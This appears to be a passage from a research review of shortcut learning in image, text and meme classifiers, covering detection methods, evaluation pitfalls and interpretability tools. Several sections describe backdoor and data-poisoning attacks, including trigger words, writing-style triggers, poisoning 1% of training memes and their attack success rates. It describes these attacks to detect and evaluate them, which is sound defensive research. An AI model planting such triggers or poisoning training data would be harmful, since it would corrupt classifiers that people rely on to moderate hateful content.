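The study found that images with a trigger had much smaller masks than clean images, even when the trigger covered the whole image. Eight such triggers worked almost as well when the training data kept only their important parts, which averaged about 40% of the image. Across 12 kinds of attack, three image collections and six network architectures, mask size detected poisoned training images with an average AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.846 for the best of five rival methods. On test images, the figures were 0.949 and 0.825. Most of these results come from CIFAR-10.

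Huang and colleagues then used the same method to look for natural shortcuts in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. For each attribute's classifier, they selected the 0.5% of photographs with the smallest masks and checked which other attributes were unusually common among them:

bias score = (share among small masks − share overall) / max(share overall, 1 − share overall)

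For example, an attribute that appears in 15% of all photographs and 95% of those with small masks has a score of 0.80 / 0.85, or 0.94. For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup had the highest scores. Other researchers had already identified both as shortcuts in CelebA.

Nobody seems to have tried this on memes, where small masks would be harder to interpret. A website's name might need only a small mask, but so might a slur. "Love the way you smell today" should need a larger one, because the classifier has to use both the words and the picture of the skunk. A length cue could also produce a large mask, since it is spread over the whole text. A small mask is therefore a reason to inspect a meme, but mask size alone does not show whether the classifier used a shortcut.

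### One word in the fine-tuning data

In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) studied a case between accidental shortcuts and deliberate attacks by adding words to the training texts of one class. Unlike in the invented attack on memes, the labels stayed correct. The experiments used LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The rank of these matrices determines how many independent changes they can make.

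In one test, every training text of a chosen class contained an added date. Mateos Salles then added dates to all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class:

| Training data | Labelled class 0 | Labelled class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates added | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates added to class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates added to class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

A single date was enough to determine the label of at least 98% of the texts. Neither paraphrasing the training data with a language model nor grammar correction reliably removed added words.

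The effect of rank was less consistent. When half of one class's training texts contained added words equal to 10% of their length, a higher rank reduced reliance on those words. With the smallest model and film reviews, accuracy on texts with the added words was 20.1 points higher than on clean texts at rank 1 and 7.0 points higher at rank 64. With one added word, Mateos Salles reports that a higher rank increased reliance. This held in a larger model for country names and HTML tags, but not for dates, where the gap fell from 4.2 to 3.6 points.

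Mateos Salles suggests checking for such words with attention entropy, which is low when a model's attention falls on a few tokens. The proposed warning sign is that one class's average entropy is below 95% of the other's. A difference in text length could produce the same sign. If a model spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, the entropy is log₂ n, which is 3.58 for 12 tokens and 4.17 for 18. A class of 12-token texts would then have 86% of the entropy of a class of 18-token texts, even if neither contained a planted word.

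In similar experiments with coloured patches on images, Mateos Salles fine-tuned only CLIP's image encoder with LoRA on CIFAR-10. When 75% of the training images in every class had that class's patch, accuracy was at most 4 percentage points higher on test images with patches than on clean ones. When all training images had one, the gap was 77 to 89 points. In the 75% case, the remaining images apparently forced the encoder to learn the objects as well. When Mateos Salles fine-tuned the image and text encoders together, the gap was usually below 0.1 points.

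The models may have relied on the patches even though the gaps are small, because if accuracy on clean images is already 95%, a helpful patch can add at most 5 percentage points. Putting one class's patch on another class's object would be a better test, like adding the dates to all the texts.

### A shared signature inside networks

In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) argue that shortcut learning causes both bias and backdoors in neural networks, and that one measurement can reveal both. They link neurons whose activations are strongly correlated, then gradually lower the correlation threshold for a link. Some links form loops, and the measurement, called persistence, is how far the threshold falls between a loop forming and other links filling it in.

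Researchers trained 70 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70 for each of eight backdoor attacks. The average persistence of the five longest-lasting loops was 0.099 for clean networks and 0.108 to 0.195 for backdoored ones. In CelebA networks that recognised blond hair, this average was 0.138 after ordinary training and 0.088 after training designed to reduce gender bias.

The averages differ, but the weakest attack's score was well within the normal range for clean networks, so the measurement could not reliably identify an individual backdoored model. Similar scores also do not prove a common cause. A related test used training images with hidden patterns that networks learn instead of the objects. These patterns raised average persistence in the ResNet-18 architecture, but four of the six kinds lowered it in DenseNet-121.

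### Attack success without an attack

A shortcut can also inflate the attack success rate. Researchers usually report this rate with clean accuracy, which *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines as the backdoored model's accuracy on unmarked examples. Neither measure shows how the model would have classified the marked examples without the attack.

Suppose a classifier trained on clean data labels memes harmless only if they are short. If 200 of 1,000 harmful test memes are short, it labels those 200 harmless. Even if adding an unfamiliar mark to all 1,000 changed no labels, the attack success rate would be 20%. On a test set of only short harmful memes, the rate would be 100%.

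Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found a severe case of this problem in plain text. They tested attacks that use a writing style, such as that of the Bible, as the trigger. On a hate speech dataset, poisoned models gave the attacker's label to 90–94% of texts rewritten in the trigger style, and models trained on clean data did so for 88–91%. When the trigger was an inserted word, the attack success rate on film reviews and offensive language was 100% for poisoned models and 8–9% for clean ones.

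The researchers attribute the high rates in clean models to rewriting, which can produce texts unlike anything in the training data or change a text's meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. The baseline also varies between datasets. With sentence structure as the trigger, a clean BERT model gave the attacker's label to 25.5% of film reviews but only 3.8% of offensive-language texts.

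Shen and colleagues propose subtracting the clean model's rate from the poisoned model's. They use the absolute difference, which would count a trigger that lowers the rate as a success, so it is better to keep the sign. The difference also has a ceiling. If a clean model already gives the attacker's label to 89% of the texts, a perfect trigger can add only 11 points. A second figure corrects for this:

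share of remaining cases changed = (poisoned rate − clean rate) / (1 − clean rate)

Suppose the length-based classifier misses 20% of marked harmful memes before poisoning and 92% afterwards. The difference is 72 points, or 90% of the cases that the clean model would have caught. For the writing styles on hate speech, the average difference was 1.7 points, or about 16% of the cases that the clean model would have caught. The triggers may have had a modest effect, but differences this small could also be chance variation between training runs.

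Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Meme Trojan* that putting triggers in 1% of training memes was enough to plant a backdoor. On the Hateful Memes dataset, triggers in the text succeeded 96–100% of the time and triggers in the picture 66–82%. Subtracting the clean model's miss rate could lower these figures considerably. A classifier with 60% accuracy on a balanced test set misses 40% of hateful memes if it makes equally many errors on both classes. An attack success rate of 70% would then be 30 points above the clean model's miss rate.

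A full comparison needs the miss rates of the clean and poisoned models on the same hateful memes, with and without the mark. If the clean model misses more memes when they are marked, the mark may cover part of the picture or disrupt the OCR. If the poisoned model misses more unmarked memes than the clean one, the false labels have made it worse at detecting hate in general. Reporting these rates separately for short and long texts would also show whether a length shortcut accounts for some of the misses.

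## What can be learned by changing the input?

Unlike accuracy on a fixed test set, comparing a classifier's output before and after an edit to the input can show that the classifier uses a particular cue. The edit has to change the cue without changing the correct label, which is difficult with memes. Most edits that researchers have tried on memes either change more than one property or leave the original words in the picture. Automatic searches can find cues that nobody suspected, but the two most relevant searches cover plain text and photographs of objects rather than memes.

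### Measuring the effect of one change

Suppose researchers want to know whether a classifier treats a website's name as a sign of harm. They take n harmless memes, add the name to each, and run the classifier on both versions. Then

average effect = (1/n) × Σ (score with the name − score without it)

With four invented memes, the calculation looks like this:

| Meme | Without the name | With the name | Change |
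|---|---|---|---|
| Roses | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Cake | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.10 |

The average effect is 0.10. Two memes also cross the threshold of 0.5, so the name causes two false alarms.

Scoring the same memes with and without the name makes the estimate much more precise. The change in score varies little from meme to meme, so the standard error of the average change is about 0.02. If the researchers had compared four memes that carry the name with four unrelated memes that don't, and the scores had been the same, the standard error would have been about 0.13, because most of the variation would have come from differences between the memes.

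Effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average. If the name raised half of the scores by 0.3 and lowered the other half by 0.3, the average effect would be 0, so it helps to also report the share of labels that changed. An effect of zero also doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the cue. If a watermark and a font both identify the website, removing only the watermark may change nothing because the classifier can still use the font.

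### When an edit changes two things

Adding a website's name also makes the text longer, so a classifier that uses text length could react to the edit without recognising the name. A control edit, which adds neutral words of the same length instead, helps to separate the two effects. If the neutral words raise the average score by 0.06, for example, the name itself accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.10 increase.

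This subtraction assumes that the two effects add up, which they may not. For example, a classifier might react to the name only in short texts. To check, researchers need four versions of each meme: short and long, each with and without the name.

An edit can also change the correct label. If 10% of the edits turn harmless memes into harmful ones, a perfect classifier's average score rises by 0.10, the same increase as in the table.

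### Ten versions of each meme

*FBHM*, a benchmark built for this kind of comparison, contains ten versions of each of 500 base memes. Only the group that the meme is about changes between versions: Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, trans people, gay people, immigrants or disabled people. The 5,000 memes cover 25 rhetorical forms, such as coded insults, fake compassion, and counterspeech, which mentions hate to oppose it. Two experts independently labelled the base memes and agreed closely (kappa 0.84).

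The researchers set aside 500 memes for training and tested models on the other 4,500, of which two-thirds are hateful. On this test set, always answering "hateful" gives a macro F1 of 0.40 and tossing a coin gives about 0.49. The models did no better:

| Model | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | Fine-tuned on MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.468 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.415 | 0.414 | 0.428 |
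| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.461 |

The first column shows that models not fine-tuned on either of the older datasets failed just as badly. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the failure proves models learn heuristics specific to those datasets. Fine-tuning on Hateful Memes raised Qwen's macro F1 on that dataset from 0.683 to 0.741 and left its score on the new memes almost unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore did not cause the failure, although what Qwen learned from it did not transfer. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, which the researchers only prompted, scored 0.524 and 0.502.

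The new memes may simply be hard for these models. Some express race through the hexadecimal codes for black and white, and others hide an insult in algebra. Most are not hard for people, though. A researcher who reviewed 200 of them rated 141 as easy and agreed with 94% of the labels.

The kind of errors the models made is better evidence of a shortcut. Without fine-tuning, Qwen's accuracy was 54.8%, which together with its macro F1 implies that it flagged about 71% of the hateful memes and 78% of the harmless ones. A model that merely found the memes difficult should flag both kinds about equally often. Many of the harmless memes combine a group's name with words about hate, as in counterspeech that begins "when u hate", and models often flagged these in the error analysis. Qwen may therefore have relied on such words, but if so, it did this before any fine-tuning on memes.

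Swapping the groups cannot confirm this, because all ten versions name a protected group. For the harmless memes, it would help to add an eleventh version about an unprotected group, such as football fans. The benchmark also reports scores by group instead of how often the answer changes within a set of ten, even though its design makes it possible to measure this.

### Does steering remove the shortcut?

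The researchers trained steering vectors on the 500 training memes, which were made from 50 base memes. These vectors are lists of numbers added to the model's activations at each layer, while the model itself stays unchanged. Training pushes the steered model towards the correct label and towards the answers the original model gives when its prompt contains 32 solved examples.

| Model with steering | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | Fine-tuned on MAMI |
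|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.728 | 0.745 | 0.754 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.581 | 0.588 | 0.716 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.525 | 0.566 | 0.519 |

Qwen improved by nearly 0.3 and InternVL by much less. The improvement suggests that Qwen already represented much of the information it needed, but the steering vectors may also have introduced a new shortcut. The test memes come from the same 25 forms as the training memes, and the form often seems to determine the label. Counterspeech is harmless by design, while all 60 memes the reviewer examined from two other families of forms were hateful. A model could therefore do well by recognising the form. Training on some forms and testing on others would show whether the steered model had learned more than to recognise forms.

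The researchers also covered parts of each of the 200 reviewed memes to see whether the steered model's answer changed. For 42 of the 50 hateful memes it had flagged correctly, the answer stayed the same whichever part they covered. They interpret this as a sign that the model combines the picture and the text. However, a model using a shortcut could also give the same answer each time if it recognised a familiar meme format from any of several parts.

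### Edits that should change the label

A good classifier should also change its answer when an edit changes the meaning. Sharma and Patil collected proposals for such edits in MemeCF, a dataset of 9,895 memes about harm, hate or sarcasm. For each meme, GPT-5.5 wrote a label, the cue that decides it and a small change that should reverse the label. Three other language models checked the results, and people then removed unreliable examples.

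One meme shows boys holding game controllers, with the text "shoot them". It is harmless, but replacing the controllers with real guns would make it a call for violence. Another meme jokes about having watched everything on Netflix. Replacing the word "Netflix" with "Jews" turns the joke into a threat.

The edits exist only as written proposals. Sharma and Patil trained and tested their models on the original memes, so their results do not show whether the edits would change a classifier's prediction. The cue annotations are labels GPT-5.5 assigned to the memes, and they do not identify the features any classifier used. GPT-5.5 placed the cue in the text for 7,495 memes, in the picture for 1,888 and in both for 512.

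Even when one word is decisive, the text alone may not be enough to classify a meme, because the word's meaning may depend on the picture. In the hate subset, 85% of the cues are in the text, but a text-only BERT classifier had an accuracy of only 63.1%.

Making the edits would be worthwhile, but a classifier could pass the test and still rely on shortcuts. Several of the published examples make a harmless meme harmful by adding a reference to a religious group: "study guide" becomes "Quran", and "Linkin Park" becomes "the mosque". A classifier that labels every meme with such a reference as harmful would get these right. The test would also need harmless edits that mention the same groups, such as replacing "study guide" with "Quran" in a meme about reading quietly.

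### Typos, paraphrases and damaged pictures

*Rainbow Noise* (Tong, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on edited memes from PrideMM, a dataset of 5,063 memes about LGBTQ+ people and politics. The models were GPT-4.1 and two classifiers trained on PrideMM: MemeCLIP, which builds on CLIP, and MemeBLIP2, which builds on BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP.

Four kinds of edit changed the separate text input:

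| Text | MemeCLIP | MemeBLIP2 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 76.8% | 73.8% |
| Translated into another language and back | 74.3% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| Typos | 72.1% | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| Added nonsense phrase, chosen to mislead | 72.5% | 74.1% | 73.6% |
| Characters changed to mislead | 70.8% | 72.4% | 74.8% |

Translating the text into another language and back comes closest to changing its wording without changing its meaning. MemeCLIP's accuracy did not change, while MemeBLIP2's fell by 4.9 points, which suggests that MemeBLIP2 relies more on particular wordings. The drop may be smaller, since it is 3.8 points when measured from the 75.7% accuracy on unedited memes reported elsewhere in the paper. The translations are also imperfect paraphrases. In the published example, "trans rights are human rights" became "trans human rights".

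We can learn less about shortcuts from the character edits. In the example given, random characters replace so many words that much of the message is unreadable, so even a classifier that used only the meaning would lose accuracy.

None of these edits changed the pictures or the words printed on them. A model that can read those words still receives the original text, which may be why GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed.

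The researchers also damaged the pictures, for example with blur and noise. This alone lowered MemeCLIP's accuracy by 2.0 points. Translating the text alone had no effect, but both changes together lowered accuracy by 8.0 points. This may be because MemeCLIP reads the words printed in the picture when the separate text changes, and cannot do so once the picture is blurred. But MemeBLIP2 did better with both changes (74.2%) than with translated text alone (71.9%), so some of these differences may be due to chance.

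Tong and colleagues then added a small module to MemeBLIP2 that adjusts its representation of the text. They call the new version the most robust of the three because its accuracy fell by only 2.0 points on average when they edited text and picture together, compared with 3.7 points for the original. But the new version started from a lower accuracy, and it was still less accurate than the original on the edited memes, averaging 70.9% compared with 72.0%.

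The paper's "absolute robustness" scores are also misleading. It reports 0.9997 for a fall in accuracy from 74.4% to 72.4%, but its formula gives 0.98 when the accuracies are entered as percentages.

### An automatic search in plain text

All of these experiments start with a cue or an edit that someone chose. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the choice for text classifiers. Their search works as follows:

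1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text, such as "contains more than 15 words".
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the software removes duplicates.
3. The software runs the code on 5,000 training texts. It keeps patterns that go along with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
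4. It looks at texts that have the pattern but a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often for these, the pattern goes on to the next step.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B checks the label.
6. The software calculates the average change in the probability of the associated label. The pattern counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points and the fall is statistically significant.

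The researchers first tried this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The search began with 625 patterns and shortlisted ten. It confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten show how the decisions came out:

| Pattern | Associated label | Average change | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
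|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | −15.0 points | 106 | Both models |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | −11.1 points | 93 | Both models |
| The second sentence has a negation | Contradicts | −7.9 points | 421 | Both models |
| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | Contradicts | −6.7 points | 75 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | −7.4 points | 27 | Neither model |

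The instructions to GPT-4o include text length as an example of what to look for, so the length pattern was not discovered unprompted. The pattern also concerns the relative length of two sentences, and a meme's text has no second sentence to compare with.

The last pattern had the strongest correlation with its label in the data, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a model need not use a strongly correlated cue. That is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it. The average change was larger than for the pattern above it, and a test with only 27 pairs would often miss a real effect of that size.

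Edits that change the correct label could cause false alarms. A reviewer checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs and found that five no longer clearly had the original label. If 10% of the edits changed the label and the classifier labeled them all correctly, they alone could lower the average by up to 10 points, as much as several of the measured effects. The actual error is probably smaller, since the five cases were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

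To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the search on film reviews. The shortlisted patterns there were words like "terrible" and "excellent", which express the sentiment the classifier should detect. When GPT-4o removed these words but kept the sentiment, BERT's output barely changed, and the search confirmed none of the 13 patterns it tested. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one training run per dataset.

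The search was less selective on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, where it confirmed all ten shortlisted patterns. Six contain the names of racial, religious or other groups, and removing them lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 43 to 52 points. A simpler search that ranked single words by their link with the label found only insults.

The largest effect, 67 points, came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". The search lists these as spurious, but an insult is often good evidence that a comment is toxic, so a person still has to decide whether a cue is evidence or a shortcut.

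The effects for individual cues are also upper limits. If a comment contains both a group's name and an insult, the standard edit removes both, and the whole change counts toward each cue's effect. With BERT, nine of the ten patterns still passed a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time.

To correct the classifier, Ravuru and Srivastava built balanced training groups using the nine patterns and retrained BERT's last layer. Its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

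### An automatic search in photographs

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, built a search for vision-language models that answer questions about objects. For each object, GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear near it, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then scores every photograph for each of these cues and ranks the photographs by score. The researchers ask the model whether the object is present in the K photographs at the top of each ranking and the K at the bottom, where K is 50 or 100. They calculate

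gap = share of "yes" answers at the top − share of "yes" answers at the bottom

and keep the cue with the largest gap. They do this separately for photographs with the object, where "yes" is correct, and for photographs without it, where "yes" is a false alarm.

On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the average results were:

| Model | Object present, cue present | Object present, cue absent | Object absent, cue present | Object absent, cue absent |
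|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

All percentages are shares of "yes" answers. Both models missed more objects when the cue was missing and reported more absent objects when it was present. Naming the strongest cue in the prompt had mixed results. On a set of ImageNet photographs chosen for such cues, naming the cue reduced Qwen2-VL's false alarms from 9.5% to 4.8%, but Llama 3.2's only from 11.0% to 10.3%.

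When people checked whether a cue was present, they agreed with the object detector in 93% of the COCO cases and 90% of the ImageNet cases. These agreement rates measure errors in the ranking, not how often the search names a cue that the model doesn't use.

Choosing the largest of many gaps can produce false findings. Suppose none of the 32 cues matters and the model recognises the object in 80% of photographs. With 100 photographs at each end of a ranking, chance alone gives each gap a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and the largest of 32 independent gaps would average about 12 points. The real figure should be lower, since the search filters out some cues and others overlap. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and reported that the signals were statistically significant, but the selected gap probably still overstates the cue's effect. Choosing the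 cue with half of the photographs and measuring its gap on the rest would remedy this.

The comparison also uses different photographs rather than two versions of the same one. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or more hidden than one on a street, and so harder to recognise even for a model that ignored the background. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that a gap of this kind measures a correlation. Pasting the same hydrant into both scenes would test the effect of the background more directly.

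A search for shortcuts in meme classifiers could combine the two methods. A language model would propose cues, and code or an object detector would find them in a large set of memes. Word count, a website's name and the share of the picture covered by text are easy to detect. Researchers would then compare memes with and without each cue, counting false alarms among harmless memes and missed cases among harmful ones. They would take the cues with the largest gaps, change them in both the picture and the extracted text of new memes, and ask people to confirm that the correct label had stayed the same.

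## What can be learned by looking inside the classifier?

Editing memes can show that a classifier uses a cue, but someone has to think of the cue first. Methods that examine the classifier's gradients and internal activations could suggest cues nobody had thought of. So far they have worked best on small, visible cues, such as a single word or a tag, and mainly for people who already knew what to look for. Most of the evidence comes from plain text, X-rays and artificial images rather than memes.

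### Scores for words and picture regions

Attribution methods give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the prediction. The scores are usually shown as a heat map, with the strongest colour on the most important words or regions. The simplest score is the gradient, but it can mislead when the model is already certain. The logistic classifier in the earlier example of competing cues relied mostly on length, and after 100 training steps it gave a long, harmful meme a 99% probability of being harmful. Slightly longer text would hardly have raised that probability, so the gradient for length was only 0.014, even though length contributed most to the prediction.

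Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a neutral input, the baseline, and moving to the real input in m small steps. If x is the input, b the baseline and f the model's output, part i gets

score_i = (x_i − b_i) × average gradient for part i at the points b + (k/m)(x − b), for k = 1 to m

With enough steps, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). In the logistic example, the probability is 0.5 at a baseline of 0 for both features and rises by 0.49 at the input. The score is 0.44 for length and 0.05 for meaning.

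The result depends on the baseline. A common baseline for pictures is an all-black image. A black pixel then always scores 0, because its difference from the baseline, x_i − b_i, is 0. The pixels of black letters on a meme would therefore score 0 even if the classifier relied on them.

Other methods, such as LIME, need no gradients. LIME hides random sets of words, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a linear model to them. The weights of this linear model are the words' scores. For pictures, LIME hides patches of similar pixels. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that these patches do not match how a model represents the picture.

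### Why length hardly shows on a heat map

The logistic classifier received length as a separate input. A real meme classifier does not, so a heat map of its inputs cannot show length separately. Suppose a classifier's score depends only on the number of words and rises by 0.05 with each one. A method that measures how the score changes when each word is removed would assign 0.05 to every word in a 20-word meme, and the heat map would show them all in the same pale colour. A classifier that gave a little weight to the meaning of every word could produce the same map.

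Integrated Gradients can miss the effect of text length completely. For text, the baseline is often a row of mask tokens as long as the real text. If the classifier's output depends only on the number of tokens, it stays the same all the way from the baseline to the meme, so every word scores 0.

Choices made during the analysis can also hide a classifier's use of text length. When Hee and colleagues summed gradients for hateful memes, they excluded the empty tokens that pad short texts because these have no meaning. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing words with pictures, but it would discard the evidence if a classifier used the amount of padding as a cue.

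Heat maps are suited to cues that occupy a particular place in the input. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and word position by looking at a dozen highlighted texts.

### Groups of similar heat maps

A heat map explains one prediction, and thousands of them are too many to read one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the copyright tags on horse photographs, grouped the maps automatically. Their method computes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and puts similar ones together. A person then looks at a few pictures from each group. Horse pictures with a tag in the same corner form a group because their maps highlight the same place.

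Maps that highlight a website's watermark could also form a group if the watermark is in the same corner of many memes. Maps that highlight a group name appearing in different places would not, unless the researchers grouped them by word instead of position. The grouping only finds patterns, so someone still has to decide whether a pattern is a shortcut. For example, many memes have text along the top, so a group of maps that highlight the top may only show that the classifier reads that text.

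### Attention maps

An attention map shows the weights that an attention layer gives to the vectors it averages. A large weight does not guarantee a large effect, because the vector it multiplies may be small. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. Later layers may also discard the result.

Hee and colleagues used attention maps to study how VisualBERT connects insults with pictures in Hateful Memes. In a hateful meme that calls a woman a dishwasher, an early layer linked the last part of "dishwasher" to seven image regions showing her. They displayed only nine of the 100 regions, and only the four of VisualBERT's 144 attention heads that best showed such links. With that many heads, a few may match the expected pattern by chance. A better test would be to switch off these heads and check whether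 the classifier still recognises the insult. Researchers did this with CLIP's text-reading heads.

### A feature can be present without being used

A linear probe trained on a model's activations to detect long texts calculates

p(long) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

where h is the list of activations and training sets w and c. If it predicts length well on new memes, the activations contain information about length. It does not follow that the model uses this information.

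Suppose two meme classifiers represent each meme with two numbers just before the output. The first, h₁, is +1 for a harmful meaning and −1 for a harmless one. The second, h₂, is −1 for a 12-word text and +1 for an 18-word text. Classifier A computes 3h₁, and classifier B computes h₁ + 2h₂. Each labels a meme harmful if its result is above 0.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a length probe | 100% | 100% |
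| Score of a harmless meme with 12 words | −3 | −3 |
| Score of a harmless meme with 18 words | −3 | +1 |
| Score of the 18-word meme after setting h₂ to 0 | −3 | −1 |

The probe works equally well on both classifiers, but only B uses text length. Changing h₂ reveals this difference, and setting h₂ to 0 corrects B's mistake.

In a real network, length is rarely a single number. It may instead correspond to a direction v in the activations, such as the one a probe finds. If v has length 1, researchers can remove that direction with

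new h = h − (h · v) v

and run the rest of the network on the result. They should also remove a random direction of the same size, because any change to the activations may disturb the output.

If harmful memes in the probe's training data mostly have long text, the probe may find a direction that mixes length with harmful meaning. Removing that direction would make the classifier worse at detecting harm even if it never used length. The probe's training data should therefore include both long and short examples of harmful and harmless memes. If removing the direction changes nothing, the classifier may still use length, since the network may also encode it in other directions.

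TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) uses such directions without removing them. The researcher collects examples with and without a concept, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations and takes v from its weights. The method then calculates

sensitivity = gradient of the class score with respect to h · v

The sensitivity along the direction of h₂ is 0 in classifier A and 2 in classifier B, so TCAV can distinguish the two classifiers, which the probe could not. TCAV's final score is the share of a class's examples with a positive sensitivity. However, the researcher still has to name the concept in advance.

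### Features without names

A sparse autoencoder searches for features without labels. It is a second network that rebuilds the activations h from a long list of numbers z, most of which are zero:

z = max(0, W h + c)

rebuilt h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant

Each feature j has a direction d_j, and z_j measures how active the feature is. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the size of z. Researchers guess what a feature represents by reading the inputs that activate it most.

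To test whether the classifier uses feature j, researchers subtract the feature's contribution, z_j d_j, from the activations and run the remaining layers. Suppose feature j is most active on long memes. If subtracting it lowers the scores of long, harmless memes, and subtracting other features of similar size does not, the classifier probably uses length. The researchers would also have to check whether the classifier still finds harmful memes after the subtraction, because the feature might represent rants and not length alone.

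Sparse autoencoders have been less useful than many researchers hoped. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 guide to the field, different teams found different features in the same model. A feature that seemed to represent God might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. In practical tasks such as lie detection, these features generally did no better than simpler methods.

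Some researchers have returned to studying individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the neurons of an early image network were confusing mostly because of its architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons in language models to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A developer who fine-tunes a vision-language model on memes could use the same comparison to see which neurons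 the training changed.

### Planted words in text

To check whether an explanation is right, researchers need a model whose shortcut they know. Bastings and colleagues trained such models on film reviews and online comments. They inserted invented words into some texts, labeled those texts according to the words, and added them to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger. The resulting models had learned the shortcut: they correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts containing the planted words, compared with about 50% for models trained only on the original data.

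The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut: a single word that determined the label, a word that determined it only when a second planted word was also present, and a pair of words whose order determined it. For each method, they counted how many of the planted words it ranked first for the single-word shortcut, or in the top two for the others. The table shows the results for short film reviews, which average 20 tokens and so are closest to memes in length. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

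| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: two words | BERT: word order | LSTM: one word | LSTM: two words | LSTM: word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The simplest method was almost perfect for BERT, but it typically found only one of two planted words for the LSTM. A method that works on one model may fail on another. The figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little.

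The score also depends on how the gradient is summarized. The gradient for a word is a vector, or list of numbers, and the first row uses the vector's length. Averaging the numbers instead reduced the score for BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4, because positive and negative numbers cancel. For example, the gradient (0.5, −0.5) has a length of 0.71 but an average of 0. Because the length has no sign, it can show that a word matters but not which label the word supports.

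Integrated Gradients hardly improved with 1,000 steps instead of 100, but the choice of baseline made a large difference. The table's baselines are mask tokens for BERT and an "unknown word" token for the LSTM. With a baseline of zeros, the score for BERT's single-word shortcut fell from 0.71 to 0.29. Hee and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to explain why VisualBERT, which is built on BERT, wrongly flagged the memes about sandwiches and goat meat. BERT's scores are a reason to check such explanations by replacing the highlighted words.

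### Shortcuts that people do not expect

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, a developer usually does not know which words to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation with images. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In the training data, the images of one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

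The researchers counted a network as a shortcut model if adding the cue to pictures from other classes switched its answer to the chosen class more than 85% of the time. For normal models, the figure had to be below 10%. They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1.

| Method | Hands, shortcut model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, shortcut model | Dogs, normal model |
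|---|---|---|---|---|
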